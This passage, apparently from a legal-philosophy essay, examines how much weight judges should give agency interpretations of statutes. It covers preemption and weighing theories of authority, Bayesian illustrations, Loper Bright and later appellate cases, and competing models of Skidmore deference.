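Whether such exceptions help depends on Raz's assumption that there is "no other relevant information available". This is true of the lights, since nothing about the next flash shows that it will be red. A judge usually has more information. Suppose an agency finds the better reading in 70 percent of cases, whether they are easy or hard. A judge working alone finds it in 80 percent of easy cases and 55 percent of hard ones. If half the cases are easy, she is right 67.5 percent of the time, so by Raz's argument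 she should always follow the agency and be right 70 percent of the time. But if she follows it only in the hard cases, she will be right 75 percent of the time.

But she must be able to tell which cases are easy, and a judge who dislikes an agency may think all her cases are easy. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa, who points out that if someone worries that her moral judgment is biased, her further deliberation may be biased too. This risk is probably the best reason for preemption in matters of belief.

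Preemption has trouble with outrageous advice, though. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She answers that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority because he trusts his belief in the doctor's authority less than his belief that this is too many pills. But he can only reach that conclusion by comparing the advice with what he already knows, and Lackey says that this "just sounds like weighing". *Preemptive Authority*, a paper on outrageous expert judgments, also finds that Zagzebski's solution does not work.

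Lackey raises a similar problem about authorities who disagree, as the two agencies did in *Gilbert*. If each authority's view replaces a person's own reasons, the person has no basis left for choosing between them.

Some philosophers defend a narrower version of preemption. Hexsel argues that a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. He thinks this version does not leave people at the mercy of experts who abuse their trust, a danger that Lackey describes in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. A narrower version is easier to defend, but the more exceptions it allows, the closer its results come to those of weighing.

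Lackey would treat every expert as an advisor whose opinion is evidence to weigh with the rest. Her model is the expert witness at a trial. Jurors often hear competing experts, and nobody tells them to let one expert's word replace everything else they have heard. In *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, which discusses English law, Ward (2016) similarly argues that only a weak form of deference to experts suits a court, or any other setting where people can publicly justify their reliance on experts.

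An advisor also has to be able to explain herself. Lackey imagines Matilda, a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda knows this only from a competent colleague, who didn't give her the test results or the reasoning. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis, but thinks she should not assert it flatly as an expert, because she can't answer the patient's questions. Much like that patient, a judge who receives an agency's conclusion without its reasoning has no way to test it, though it may well be right.

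Lackey adds that a layperson who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains the matter better. That is true, but an expert can explain a matter well and still be wrong about it.

### Schauer on "persuasive authority"

Lawyers use the phrase "persuasive authority" for sources that a court may follow but need not, such as a decision from another state. Schauer argues that the phrase contradicts itself. A judge convinced by the other court's reasoning is learning from it, as she might from a good argument made by her brother-in-law. If she follows the decision because of which court made it, she doesn't need to find the reasoning convincing.

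Schauer suspects that most citations of this kind have little to do with persuasion. Judges often refer to the "weight of judicial opinion" or to what "most courts have held" without explaining why those courts held it. He prefers the term "optional authority" because a judge's freedom to ignore these sources is what distinguishes them.

A judge can treat a court's decisions as authoritative even when she isn't required to follow them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has a reputation for expertise in securities law. A judge in another region who distrusts her own grasp of the subject may follow that court's decisions because she is persuaded that its judges are more reliable than she is. She may do so even if she can't evaluate the decisions or suspects that one of them is mistaken.

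Reyes Barros (2017) replies in *Reasoning with persuasive precedent* that we should understand persuasive authorities as theoretical authorities that give practical reasons. A theoretical authority, such as an expert, is an authority on what to believe, while a practical authority is an authority on what to do. This account fits the Second Circuit example fairly well, because the judge relies on that court's knowledge of securities law, which gives her a reason to decide her case in a particular way.

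Schauer is right that being convinced by an argument differs from trusting its source, and he accepts that a person may have both kinds of reason for the same belief. A judge can therefore be partly convinced by a document and partly trust its source. In *Skidmore*, Justice Jackson relied on both the Administrator's reasoning and his experience. Lawyers still disagree about which of these should matter under *Skidmore*. If both do, a judge who finds an agency's argument only partly convincing could give it somewhat more weight because of the agency's experience.

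### When an argument makes its source irrelevant

In a 2007 blog post, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, the rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an expert's standing matters less the more of the expert's argument one can assess. Suppose a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons. It is sensible to believe the geologist and doubt the boy. But if both then present full, equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, a reader who understands the arguments has little reason left to prefer the geologist. Credentials do not make arguments irrelevant in the same way. If two physicists are equally qualified but one gives a good argument and the other a bad one, the good argument still deserves more weight.

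Yudkowsky's explanation is that there tends to be good evidence for true claims, and experts who see that evidence come to believe them. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good evidence exists, but someone who has already examined the evidence doesn't need that sign.

One of his examples is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90 percent of the time when it is on. A person who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9 percent chance that the pavement is slippery. Once she knows that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 percent, and being told that it is night does not change it. In the language of probability, the sprinkler "screens off" the night. In the same way, a fully assessed argument screens off the expert's belief:

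P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Lackey also uses the phrase "screens off", but for the opposite relation. In Zagzebski's account, the authority's testimony screens off the layperson's own reasons. The two ideas apply to different readers. If a layperson can't follow the technical evidence, her own impression of it may be worth almost nothing once she knows what an expert concluded from it, whereas the expert's conclusion becomes redundant if she can follow all of the evidence.

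Few readers can follow all of an expert's reasoning. Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can eliminate reliance on authority. An expert is more likely than a novice to know of any evidence against a claim, so an expert's support for the claim is some sign that there isn't much. Some steps in an argument also depend on intuitions that take years of experience to acquire, and experts may write down only part of what convinced them.

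The Administrator's argument in *Skidmore* shows this limit. A judge could follow his distinction between sleeping and playing dominoes but couldn't know whether it would work in other trades. The Administrator had investigated many of them, so the judge could treat his continued support for the distinction as further evidence for it.

### How far an endorsement should move a judge

The probabilities that follow are an illustration and do not describe a real agency. A judge has studied a statute with two possible readings, A and B, and gives A a probability of 0.45. She then learns that the agency endorses A, but not why. The agency endorses the better reading 70 percent of the time, so the probability that it endorses A is 0.7 if A is better and 0.3 if B is better. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the endorsement is if A is better, is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. To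 revise her view, the judge multiplies her original odds by this ratio:

(0.45 / 0.55) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 1.91

Odds of 1.91 to 1 amount to a probability of about 0.66. She had leaned slightly towards B and should now prefer A.

Suppose instead that the agency would endorse A 90 percent of the time if A is better and 85 percent of the time if it isn't, perhaps because A gives the agency more power. The ratio is 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, so the probability of A rises only to about 0.46 and the judge should stay with B. When A is the better reading, this agency endorses it more often than the first agency would, but its endorsement is almost no evidence for A because it would probably have endorsed A even if A were not better.

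Schauer suggests that lawyers expect little more than this from a citation. He compares their practice to the federal rule that evidence is relevant if it makes a fact even slightly more or less probable. By that standard, a lawyer could properly cite the second agency's endorsement, although it should rarely change a judge's mind.

An agency's endorsement should add less to a judge's confidence once the agency explains its reasoning. Suppose the first agency publishes its argument, and its merits raise the judge's probability for A from 0.45 to 0.60. If she can assess the argument completely, she should stay at 0.60. If she also multiplies her odds by 2.33 because the agency endorses A, she will reach 0.78 and will have counted the agency's reasons twice, the error that Raz warned against. If she can't check every step, the endorsement should still count for something. If it now multiplies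 her odds by 1.2, for example, she will reach about 0.64.

She can therefore avoid double counting, without letting the agency's view replace her own, by asking how much the endorsement adds to what she has already learned from the argument. This weakens Raz's case for preemption for beliefs, but not for disputes that somebody has to end.

Judges never have such exact figures, but they can often tell whether an agency was likely to take a position regardless of its merits. If an agency reverses its reading when a new administration arrives, that is some evidence that it would have endorsed whichever reading suited its new leaders.

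## Loper Bright (2024) and the courts since

In June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that the old rule let agencies change their readings too freely and left anyone who tried to plan around them "in an eternal fog of uncertainty".

The Court had agreed to decide only whether to keep *Chevron*. It sent the herring boat dispute back to the lower courts without ruling on whether the owners had to pay for observers. The opinion therefore gave judges some general remarks on how to treat an agency's reading of a statute, but no example of the Court applying them.

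### What Loper Bright left of respect

Roberts pointed out that section 706 sets lenient standards for reviewing an agency's factual findings and policy choices, but none for reviewing its interpretation of a statute. In his view, every statute has a "single, best meaning", and a judge must use every available tool to look for it. A reasonable reading is no longer enough, because "if it is not the best, it is not permissible".

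The government had defended *Chevron* partly by arguing that agencies know their subjects better than judges do. Roberts answered that a court can use this knowledge and still decide for itself. It may "seek aid from the interpretations of those responsible for implementing particular statutes", as the Court had said in *Skidmore*. An agency's reading may be "especially useful" if the agency adopted it around the time of enactment and has kept to it since, and "especially informative" to the extent that it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. In the herring dispute, for example, the Fisheries Service knew what an observer costs and why it needed the data, but this knowledge is little help in deciding whether Congress, which made three other groups of vessels pay, meant to spare the herring fleet.

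Most of this language is permissive. Courts "may" seek aid, and attention to the executive's judgment "may help inform" their own. But Roberts also presumed that Congress expects courts to interpret statutes "with due respect for the views of the Executive Branch", which sounds more like a duty. Lower courts have quoted both kinds.

Congress can still give an agency discretion by statute. It may tell the agency to define a term, fill in the details of a scheme, or regulate as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it. An agency does not need Skidmore weight for choices covered by such a grant, so government lawyers have good reason to look for one.

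Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the opinion and wrote separately about precedent. He thought a judge should weigh an earlier decision by the quality of its reasoning and its consistency with related decisions, and stay open to the possibility that it is right in ways not obvious at first. These considerations resemble Jackson's factors in *Skidmore*. Gorsuch was less generous to agencies. He wrote of respect for their contemporaneous and consistent views, but denied that the government could bind judges "always to its latest word".

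Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, said the majority had made clear that Skidmore deference "continues to apply". She doubted that this would simplify anything. She predicted that judges who had argued about whether a statute was ambiguous would now argue about what "respect" requires. The federal appeals courts began arguing about that within months.

### Four petty thefts in Reno

Christian Lopez's mother brought him to the United States from Mexico when he was about two. As an adult he pleaded guilty to a weapons felony and to four counts of petit larceny under a Reno city ordinance. The government tried to deport him under a statute that covers people convicted of two or more "crimes involving moral turpitude" that did not arise from a single scheme.

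Whether a theft involves moral turpitude had traditionally depended on whether the thief meant to keep the property permanently. In 2016 the Board of Immigration Appeals, the agency tribunal that hears appeals in deportation cases, surveyed the criminal law of all fifty states and concluded that they now regarded many temporary takings as being as culpable as permanent ones. It therefore decided that a theft also involves moral turpitude if the thief intends a taking that substantially erodes the owner's property rights.

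In the Ninth Circuit's *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), a three-judge panel held that the Board's 2016 decision deserved respect under *Skidmore*. Judge Sidney Thomas called the decision thorough and well reasoned. He acknowledged that it contradicted the Board's earlier position, but thought the Board had carefully explained the change and kept its underlying distinction between reprehensible and less culpable conduct. The panel then found that the Reno ordinance covered only thefts that met the Board's definition, so Lopez lost. Judge Gabriel Sanchez agreed that the Board deserved respect, but dissented because the ordinance does not define an intent to deprive and so might also cover lesser takings.

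The panel was generous about consistency, whereas in *Gilbert* two short letters had counted heavily against the EEOC. A court that describes an agency's position as broadly as Thomas did will find almost any new reading consistent with that position. Contributors to the Yale Journal on Regulation have since disagreed about how broad the description should be.

Two law professors, Michael Kagan and Christopher Walker, urged the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before a larger panel, but it refused in August 2025. In a dissent published with *Lopez v. Bondi* (2025), Judge Patrick Bumatay wrote that the panel had revived *Chevron* "under the alias of 'Skidmore deference'". He thought the panel should have started by asking what the statute meant, not whether the Board's reading deserved respect, since a reading can be thorough, well reasoned and consistent with other authorities without being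 the best one. He added that the Board has no special expertise in moral turpitude and that agencies have an interest in winning.

He was right about the order of the questions, because a judge who starts by assessing the agency's work may never compare its reading with the alternatives. But his claim that the majority offered "zero statutory analysis" seems too strong. Thomas compared the Board's definition with the court's earlier decisions on moral turpitude, the Supreme Court's definition of theft in other contexts and the Model Penal Code, an influential model for state criminal laws. *Chevron* would not have required any of that once the court found the Board's reading reasonable.

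The survey of state laws is also good evidence on this particular question. The Ninth Circuit's definition of moral turpitude refers to "accepted moral standards", and what fifty legislatures punish is some indication of those standards. A judge can check such a survey without trusting the Board, and it would be just as useful if Lopez's lawyer had compiled it.

Bumatay had a better case on another of Lopez's arguments. The deportation statute spares people who receive a full pardon, and Lopez argued that the statute could not apply to him because nobody could pardon his city offences. The panel thought the statute's plain language ruled this out but, according to Bumatay, still gave the Board's view Skidmore deference. Since the nineteenth century, courts have refused to give weight to an official's reading that contradicts a statute's plain words, and there is equally little reason to give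 it weight when it matches them.

Despite *Lopez*, the Ninth Circuit does not always treat the Board's views as decisive. In *Nolasco-Rodriguez v. Bondi* (2025), an unpublished ruling on an assault conviction, the court wrote that the Board's readings of the same phrase get Skidmore deference "at most". It found that the two Board decisions before it would not change the outcome even with that deference.

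### Precedents from the Chevron years

Lopez also argued that his four thefts, all committed in May 2019, formed a single scheme. But a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision had deferred under *Chevron* to the Board's view that crimes are not part of a single scheme if each is complete in itself. The panel followed that decision because Roberts had written that holdings based on *Chevron* remain precedent. A court needs a special justification to overrule one, and the holding's reliance on *Chevron* is not enough.

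Justice Kagan had predicted that a court eager to overrule a precedent based on *Chevron* would always find some justification. Judge Bumatay, by contrast, thought the panel had a duty to reconsider the 2019 decision. The Ninth Circuit has so far neither found such a justification nor accepted such a duty. In *Bahena-Barreto v. Bondi* (2026), it cited *Lopez* and again treated an earlier immigration precedent as binding.

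People whose cases were still open in 2024 did better. NIPNLG (2024), an immigrants' rights organisation, lists several appeals court rulings deferring to the Board that the Supreme Court vacated after *Loper Bright*, including rulings on the meaning of child abuse, moral turpitude and even "conviction". So an agency's reading could remain settled precedent in one region while a court elsewhere had to consider a similar one afresh, depending on when somebody had appealed.

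### Nicoletti and Mayfield

The Fourth Circuit, an appeals court based in Virginia, took a similar view to the *Lopez* panel in *Nicoletti v. Bayless*, a case about how the Bureau of Prisons calculated a prisoner's time credits under the First Step Act, a sentencing reform law. According to McGinnis and Pillari, the trial court had relied on *Chevron*. The Fourth Circuit vacated the trial court's decision in January 2025. *Post Loper Bright, Courts Differ on How to Handle Skidmore* (2025), a summary by the law firm Benesch, quotes the judges as saying that *Loper Bright* "does not appear to impact the framework established in Skidmore". They told the trial court to examine how persuasive the Bureau's interpretation was, or how far its persuasiveness "requires deference".

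The trial court could no longer defer just because the statute was unclear. The Fourth Circuit made the *Skidmore* inquiry compulsory, although Roberts had said only that courts may seek an agency's aid. The idea that persuasiveness can require deference is also open to Scalia's objection in *Kasten*. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the Fourth Circuit cited *Lopez* with approval and gave "Skidmore respect" to the Board's rule on theft.

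In *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, whose judgment the Supreme Court had reversed in *Skidmore*, doubted that the standard still has a use. Like *Skidmore*, the case concerned the Fair Labor Standards Act, specifically its overtime exemption for executives and other white-collar employees. The Department of Labor requires these employees to earn a minimum salary before an employer can treat them as exempt, and Mayfield argued that the department had no power to set that requirement.

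Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wondered "what work Skidmore deference can do" given two of Roberts's statements. He had written that the best reading is the one a court would have reached "if no agency were involved", and that no other reading is permissible. It seemed to follow that if the agency's reading is the best one, "no deference is needed", and if it is not, it lacks persuasive force and deserves none.

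This is Scalia's objection, now with a majority opinion behind it. It is hard to answer if the judge has already identified the best reading. But a judge who is still unsure may find that reading by learning from an agency's long experience. Roberts must have allowed for this, since he counted the agency's experience among the information at a court's disposal. His remark about a case with no agency makes sense if it concerns what the statute means, which an agency's involvement does not change, even though it can change what a judge knows about the statute.

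Elrod's doubts about *Skidmore* did not affect the result. According to Benesch, the Fifth Circuit upheld the salary rule after using all the relevant tools of interpretation to reach its own conclusion. Bloomberg Law reports that the court also found *Skidmore* satisfied in any event, because the department had issued minimum salary rules for decades and had always claimed the power to do so. The Fourth Circuit, unlike the Fifth, endorsed the standard, but it has not yet ruled for the Bureau of Prisons.

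Judge John Nalbandian of the Sixth Circuit wrote in a 2025 concurrence, quoted by Jacobi and Mickel, that *Skidmore* "has taken on new life" and that nothing in the Administrative Procedure Act had displaced or expanded it. Some courts consider the *Skidmore* factors without citing the case.

### Ghost guns and the Supreme Court's silence

The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. In the fax case it did not explain how much respect is "appropriate". Three months earlier, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), it had upheld federal regulations on "ghost guns", hard-to-trace firearms that people assemble from parts.

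Eric Bolinder, a law professor who had argued against the government when *Loper Bright* was in the appeals court, told Bloomberg Law that the justices used *Skidmore* in the ghost-gun case without citing it. He takes this as a sign that *Skidmore* is an optional canon that applies only to a reading an agency adopted when the statute passed and has kept ever since. Roberts's permissive language fits the view that the canon is optional, but Bolinder's limit on when it applies is too narrow. Roberts wrote that these early, consistent readings may be *especially* useful, which implies that others can be useful too, and he treated expertise as a separate source of persuasive power. The Administrator's brief in *Skidmore* would have carried little weight if only its date and history had counted.

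### A tax regulation and a furnace standard

In July 2026 the Court of Federal Claims, a trial court for money claims against the government, gave no weight to a Treasury regulation. *Keysight Technologies v. United States* concerned a tax on certain income that American companies earn through foreign subsidiaries. Because of how Congress timed the tax, companies whose tax year differed from the calendar year could have transactions in an untaxed gap period that could produce deductions later. The Treasury thought this unfair and issued a regulation to prevent it, but Keysight wanted its deduction.

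*Tax Regulations Go Down* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts that the Treasury first claimed Congress had delegated the question to it, citing its general power to issue "all needful rules and regulations". The court replied that an unlimited power to decide which rules are needful would undo *Loper Bright*. The Treasury then relied on the specific subsection about the tax, but that subsection did not mention the Secretary of the Treasury, although others in the same section expressly told him to issue regulations.

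The court considered whether the Treasury's interpretation was persuasive only after it had rejected both claims. The statute refers to deductions "properly allocable" to income, and the Treasury argued that this phrase was ambiguous and that its explanation deserved weight. The court found that the explanation lacked both reasoning and consistency. The regulation's formality might have mattered a good deal under *Chevron*, but it did not help the Treasury here because the court had found no delegation and no convincing argument.

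In *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy*, the government has abandoned a reading that a court upheld, a situation *Skidmore*'s factors were not really designed for. A federal statute forbids the Department of Energy to set an efficiency standard that would remove products with certain "performance characteristics" from the market. In 2021 the department decided that the older type of gas furnace and water heater, which does not condense its exhaust, offers no protected characteristic that the more efficient condensing type lacks. In 2023 it issued standards that the older type cannot meet. Switching to a condensing model often requires new venting, and gas associations sued.

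In November 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the standards by two votes to one. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, the majority reasoned that Congress had given the department "a degree of discretion" to define a performance characteristic. The associations took the case to the Supreme Court, arguing that this was improper deference. By then there was a new administration, and in April 2026 the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer before the Court, agreed with the associations that the department had misread the statute. On 8 June the Court vacated the ruling and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of his position, giving no other reasons.

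Neither of the department's readings now looks strong under *Skidmore*. The department has since contradicted its 2021 reading, and its new reading appears in a brief, reverses the old one and followed a change of administration. Because this inconsistent record supports neither side, a judge who wants help from the department will have to rely on its arguments. If the appeals court was right that Congress gave the department discretion, however, the Solicitor General's change of mind should not by itself defeat the 2023 standards, which remain in force, though the department says it is considering new ones. *Chenery* adds a further difficulty, because the government now says the department's own grounds were mistaken.

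The case is unusual because it reached a court. Mondaq counts only about a dozen appliance-standard disputes in the federal courts in more than four decades. The department can calculate penalties of up to $575 per violation but often accepts far less from companies that settle, so few of them contest its interpretations. An old interpretation of this statute may therefore have survived because litigation is expensive, so its survival is weak evidence that anyone found it convincing.

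### California's Yamaha standard

*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute and does not tell state courts how to treat state agencies. California's supreme court had already declined to adopt *Chevron* in *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Citing *Skidmore*, it held that an agency interpretation's power to persuade depends on the circumstances and on factors that support its merit. Bloomberg Law's *California Was Decades Ahead of Loper Bright on Agency Deference* (2025) lists among these the agency's technical knowledge, the care it took, how long it has held its view and whether it invited public comment. Shortly before *Loper Bright*, the same court used this approach to reject the Board of Equalization's reading of the word "stock" in a tax statute. Lower courts in California have continued to follow *Yamaha* since 2024 and often give agencies "great weight".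 The Bloomberg Law article, written by practitioners in this field, predicts that federal judges will give somewhat less under a nominally almost identical standard.

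## Whether Skidmore weight is deference or independent judgment

Justice Jackson's factors in *Skidmore* help a judge decide how much weight an agency's reading deserves. They help less when the reading deserves a good deal of weight but the judge still slightly prefers another. Neither Jackson nor Chief Justice Roberts in *Loper Bright* said which reading the judge should then adopt. Scholars have offered at least three answers.

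Kristin Hickman and Matthew Krueger named two models of *Skidmore* review in 2007. Under one, the independent-judgment model, an agency's reading counts only as far as its arguments persuade the court, like any litigant's. *The Skidmore Compromise* (Zaic 2026) gives the example of *White v. Burlington Northern*, in which an employee and the EEOC asked a federal appeals court to adopt the agency's definition of an "adverse employment action". The judges quoted *Skidmore* on the value of agency guidance and then kept the definition from their own earlier cases.

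Under the sliding-scale model, a court owes an agency's reading more or less deference according to the Skidmore factors. Hickman and Krueger wrote that a court applying this model may not reject the reading "solely because it differs from the court's preferred interpretation". In *Heartland By-Products v. United States*, a 2001 case about how to classify imported sugar syrup, the appeals court deferred to the Customs Service's ruling because the agency had answered the industry's comments, explained the ruling logically and drawn on long experience.

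Zaic rejects both models and proposes a tiebreaker. The judge first uses every other tool of interpretation. If two readings still seem equally plausible, she adopts the agency's, provided the agency reasoned validly and thoroughly from experience. If she prefers either reading even slightly, she follows her preference. Zaic leaves consistency out of this test because he thinks the age and stability of a reading may be evidence of what a statute means, which the judge should count before declaring a tie.

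### One dispute under three rules

Suppose a federal statute requires every ferry to carry a life jacket for each "passenger". One operator lets off-duty employees travel free and does not count them. The agency that administers the statute said in a guidance document that they are passengers. It issued the document ten years ago, long after Congress passed the statute, following a two-year study of evacuations, and has kept that view since. When the agency sues, the operator argues that a passenger is someone who pays a fare.

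The judge studies the statute and both sides' arguments. So far she has given the agency credit for any argument she can assess, but none for its experience or the care it took. In one version of the case, she thinks there is a 52 percent chance that the operator's reading is better. In the other, she thinks the chance is 50 percent.

| Rule | Judge leans 52 to 48 towards the operator | Judge is evenly divided |
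|---|---|---|
| Independent judgment | Operator wins | No answer until she finds another reason to choose |
| Sliding scale | Agency wins, because careful and consistent guidance earns substantial weight | Agency wins |
| Tiebreaker | Operator wins | Agency wins |

The sliding-scale result depends on the quality of the guidance and how far the judge already leans. If the agency had written only a two-line letter, its reading might have had too little weight to overcome even a small lean towards the operator, though any weight at all would decide an evenly balanced case. If the judge had leaned 80 to 20 towards the operator, the agency would probably have lost despite its two-year study.

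Even then, the agency could have won under *Chevron* if the judge found the word "passenger" ambiguous and the agency's reading reasonable. Peter Strauss, a law professor, had this difference in mind in 2012 when he called the word "deference" too confusing and suggested "Chevron space" and "Skidmore weight" instead. Space is the area within which a reasonable agency reading prevails over any other, while weight is something a judge considers in reaching her own conclusion.

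Strauss's terms clearly distinguish *Chevron* from *Skidmore*, but they do not settle which of the three rules *Skidmore* requires. Zaic classes Strauss's proposal as a form of independent judgment because the judge still decides. Yet Strauss would have the judge give weight to an agency's probable expertise, and give less if the agency keeps changing its position, which sounds a lot like a sliding scale.

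The tiebreaker is hard to justify as a way of finding the right answer, although it looks like a sensible middle course in the table. Zaic says that it never moves a judge away from what she considers the best meaning. But if the agency's endorsement is evidence of the best meaning, she should also count it when she leans 52 to 48 against the agency's reading, and a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 would be enough to reverse that lean. If the endorsement is not evidence, it cannot help her find the best meaning even in a tie, and she would be siding with the agency purely out of respect.

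Zaic's own example of deference supports the same conclusion. A student is stuck on a multiple-choice question, and his friend Martha thinks the answer is C. Zaic accepts that her opinion deserves more weight if she is a state mathematics champion. That is surely just as true if the student leans slightly towards B as if he has no idea.

A better argument for the tiebreaker is that it saves judges work. Zaic cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who suggests that considerations that are controversial or hard to assess make good tiebreakers, because judges then rarely have to assess them. Thoroughness is such a consideration, as Justices Rehnquist and Brennan showed when they disagreed in *Gilbert* about the EEOC's eight years of work. A judge who applied the tiebreaker would lose some useful evidence in close cases but avoid most arguments of that kind.

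### The case against extra weight

McGinnis and Pillari instead distinguish educational Skidmore from deferential Skidmore. Educational Skidmore treats an agency's reading as information, "just like a learned treatise or expert amicus brief", which a court credits as far as its reasoning and facts deserve. Deferential Skidmore gives the reading extra weight because it comes from an agency. They accept the educational version and think the deferential one is unlawful. In the ferry case, their judge would read the evacuation study closely and might well change her mind because of what it says, but she would not do so merely because a careful agency had produced it.

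McGinnis and Pillari argue mainly from section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which, as Roberts also noted, provides for lenient review of an agency's facts and policy choices but not of its legal conclusions. They add history to show that Congress did this deliberately. Until shortly before the Act, appeals courts reviewed facts afresh in equity, the branch of law that deals with remedies such as injunctions. Congress therefore knew how to make review more lenient than it had been, and did so only for facts. The House committee that considered the bill wrote that courts, not agencies, should settle legal questions "in the last analysis".

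McGinnis and Pillari reject the idea that Congress silently adopted *Skidmore* when it passed the Act two years after the decision. They argue that this kind of adoption needs a legal term that already carried the older meaning, and they find none in section 706, where the words "decide" and "interpret" do not suggest deference.

This argument is strong against any rule that makes a judge accept a reading she thinks is wrong, but weaker against giving a reading extra weight. A judge who partly trusts a well-informed source still decides the question herself, and the committee's phrase "in the last analysis" allows her to take advice before she decides.

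McGinnis and Pillari accept the old canon that favours early readings of a statute, whose authors may have understood it in ways a modern judge cannot recover. They distinguish this canon from deferential Skidmore partly because it is much older than the Act. But the canon shows that a judge can exercise independent judgment and still rely on knowledge she cannot check. The argument from section 706 therefore depends a good deal on whether an agency's expertise is also knowledge that a judge cannot check.

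Their second objection is about fairness. The government is often a party to the case, and under deferential Skidmore it gets credit for its expertise that its opponent cannot get. They cite *Amerada Hess Pipeline Corp. v. FERC* (1997), a dispute about the meaning of a settlement agreement. The appeals court deferred to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission because the Commission had greater technical expertise "than does the Court". The challengers were pipeline companies with deep experience of the same rate-setting practices. The agreement was not a statute, but it is still a good example because the court compared the Commission's knowledge only with its own, when it should also have asked how much the companies knew.

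The judge could remedy that unfairness by crediting both sides' experience and allowing for both sides' interests, rather than ignoring experience altogether. A ferry operator that saves money by leaving employees out of its count has a reason to favour its own reading. An agency may also want to win, or to widen its powers, but the ferry agency had at least committed itself to its reading ten years before this lawsuit. If a trade association had published an equally careful study against its members' interests, a fair judge should probably credit that too.

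Justice Gorsuch's concurrence in *Loper Bright* gives McGinnis and Pillari some support. He distinguished respect from deference, writing that the Court had long given "great respect" to the executive's contemporaneous and consistent views, but that traditionally this "did not mean a court had to 'defer'" to them. For McGinnis and Pillari, a judge respects a view by engaging seriously with it and defers to it by giving it presumptive or added weight. They also read Gorsuch and Justice Thomas as rejecting any such weight.

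Gorsuch's distinction clearly excludes *Chevron*. It does less to separate the three rules in the ferry case, since the judge can reject a poor agency reading under any of them. But it could change how much the guidance counts, because Gorsuch stressed readings that are both early and consistent, and the ferry guidance is consistent but came long after the statute.

### Whether experts can explain themselves

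McGinnis and Pillari argue, third, that agencies do not need extra weight because they can explain what they know. Before an agency adopts a reading, its experts have to persuade the officials in charge, who are often not experts. If the experts can explain the reading to those officials, they can explain it to a judge. If the officials adopted the reading without consulting the experts, it does not reflect expertise.

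McGinnis and Pillari doubt that a court could find out whether an agency's reading came from its experts or its political appointees. Political appointees run most agencies and sometimes overrule their scientists, and a legal privilege usually lets the government withhold the internal memoranda that would show who decided what. This is a problem for any judge who gives weight to expertise. Jackson's factors partly address it, since a reading that has survived several changes of administration is less likely to be one party's policy.

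Experts can explain much of what agencies know. The evacuation study might show that off-duty employees often travel on the most crowded sailings, and a judge can understand that as easily as the head of the agency can. But a busy administrator may accept a proposal without following every step of the reasoning, because the staff who made it have been reliable for years. The experts then don't have to communicate everything they know, and the administrator is doing roughly what a sliding-scale judge does.

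An example that McGinnis and Pillari use against Justice Kagan also shows the difficulty. In her *Loper Bright* dissent, she asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a statute that the Food and Drug Administration administers. McGinnis and Pillari report that after two Google searches they determined that such a chain is a protein. But the textbook definition they quote covers only compounds "of high molar mass", so a judge would still have to decide how large the molecule must be. An official who has dealt with many borderline products probably has a better sense of where a line would cause trouble, and could explain some of that in a brief, but perhaps not all.

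McGinnis and Pillari point out that judges manage complicated patent, antitrust and medical cases without deferring to the government. They can hear experts from both sides or appoint their own. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks judges are helpless without *Skidmore*. But a judge who hears two experts on a drug patent considers how much relevant work each has done as well as their arguments, because she cannot repeat that work herself. The comparison supports treating experts equally more than it supports ignoring their experience.

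### The case for keeping some deference

McGinnis and Pillari report that most scholars think *Skidmore* deference survived *Loper Bright*. Bernard Bell (2025), whom they cite, argues that the decision restored it as the "preeminent approach" to agency readings, though judges now pay closer attention to statutory text. Hickman, in *Anticipating a New Modern Skidmore Standard* (2025), also thinks the Court approved giving agencies respect or weight. She warns that the refinements courts have applied to *Skidmore* over eighty years may not fit all of the Court's reasoning. One such refinement, according to Zaic, is that many appeals courts turned to the *Skidmore* factors only after finding a statute ambiguous.

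Hickman treats *Skidmore* as a substantive canon, a rule of interpretation that promotes some value beyond the words of the statute. The best-known example is the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve certain doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. A judge who applies lenity still interprets the statute herself. By the same reasoning, she could give an agency's careful reading some extra weight and still exercise independent judgment.

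McGinnis and Pillari object that a true canon binds a court whenever it applies, whereas *Skidmore* weight varies from case to case. That test seems too strict, because the respect courts gave to early readings in the nineteenth century also varied with the strength of the doubt, and they call that a canon. Their better objection is that lenity protects people who face punishment, while *Skidmore* favours a particular interpreter and so needs a different justification.

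Thomas Merrill (2024) is hard to place on either side. Zaic quotes him as saying that *Loper Bright* leaves one standard of review, independent judgment, and makes *Skidmore* one of several canons that courts may use to find the best reading. McGinnis and Pillari cite the same article as partial support for their own view, because Merrill thinks a court may defer to an agency only as far as the court's canons warrant. Whether the ferry agency would get any deference depends on what the *Skidmore* canon contains, which Merrill regards as unresolved.

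Some defenders of deference rely less on expertise than on national uniformity. In her dissent, Kagan cited evidence that deference "fosters agreement among judges". If appeals courts disagree about off-duty employees, a ferry company may need different numbers of life jackets on different coasts. In 1944, Jackson similarly worried that employers might face one standard from the Administrator and another from the courts.

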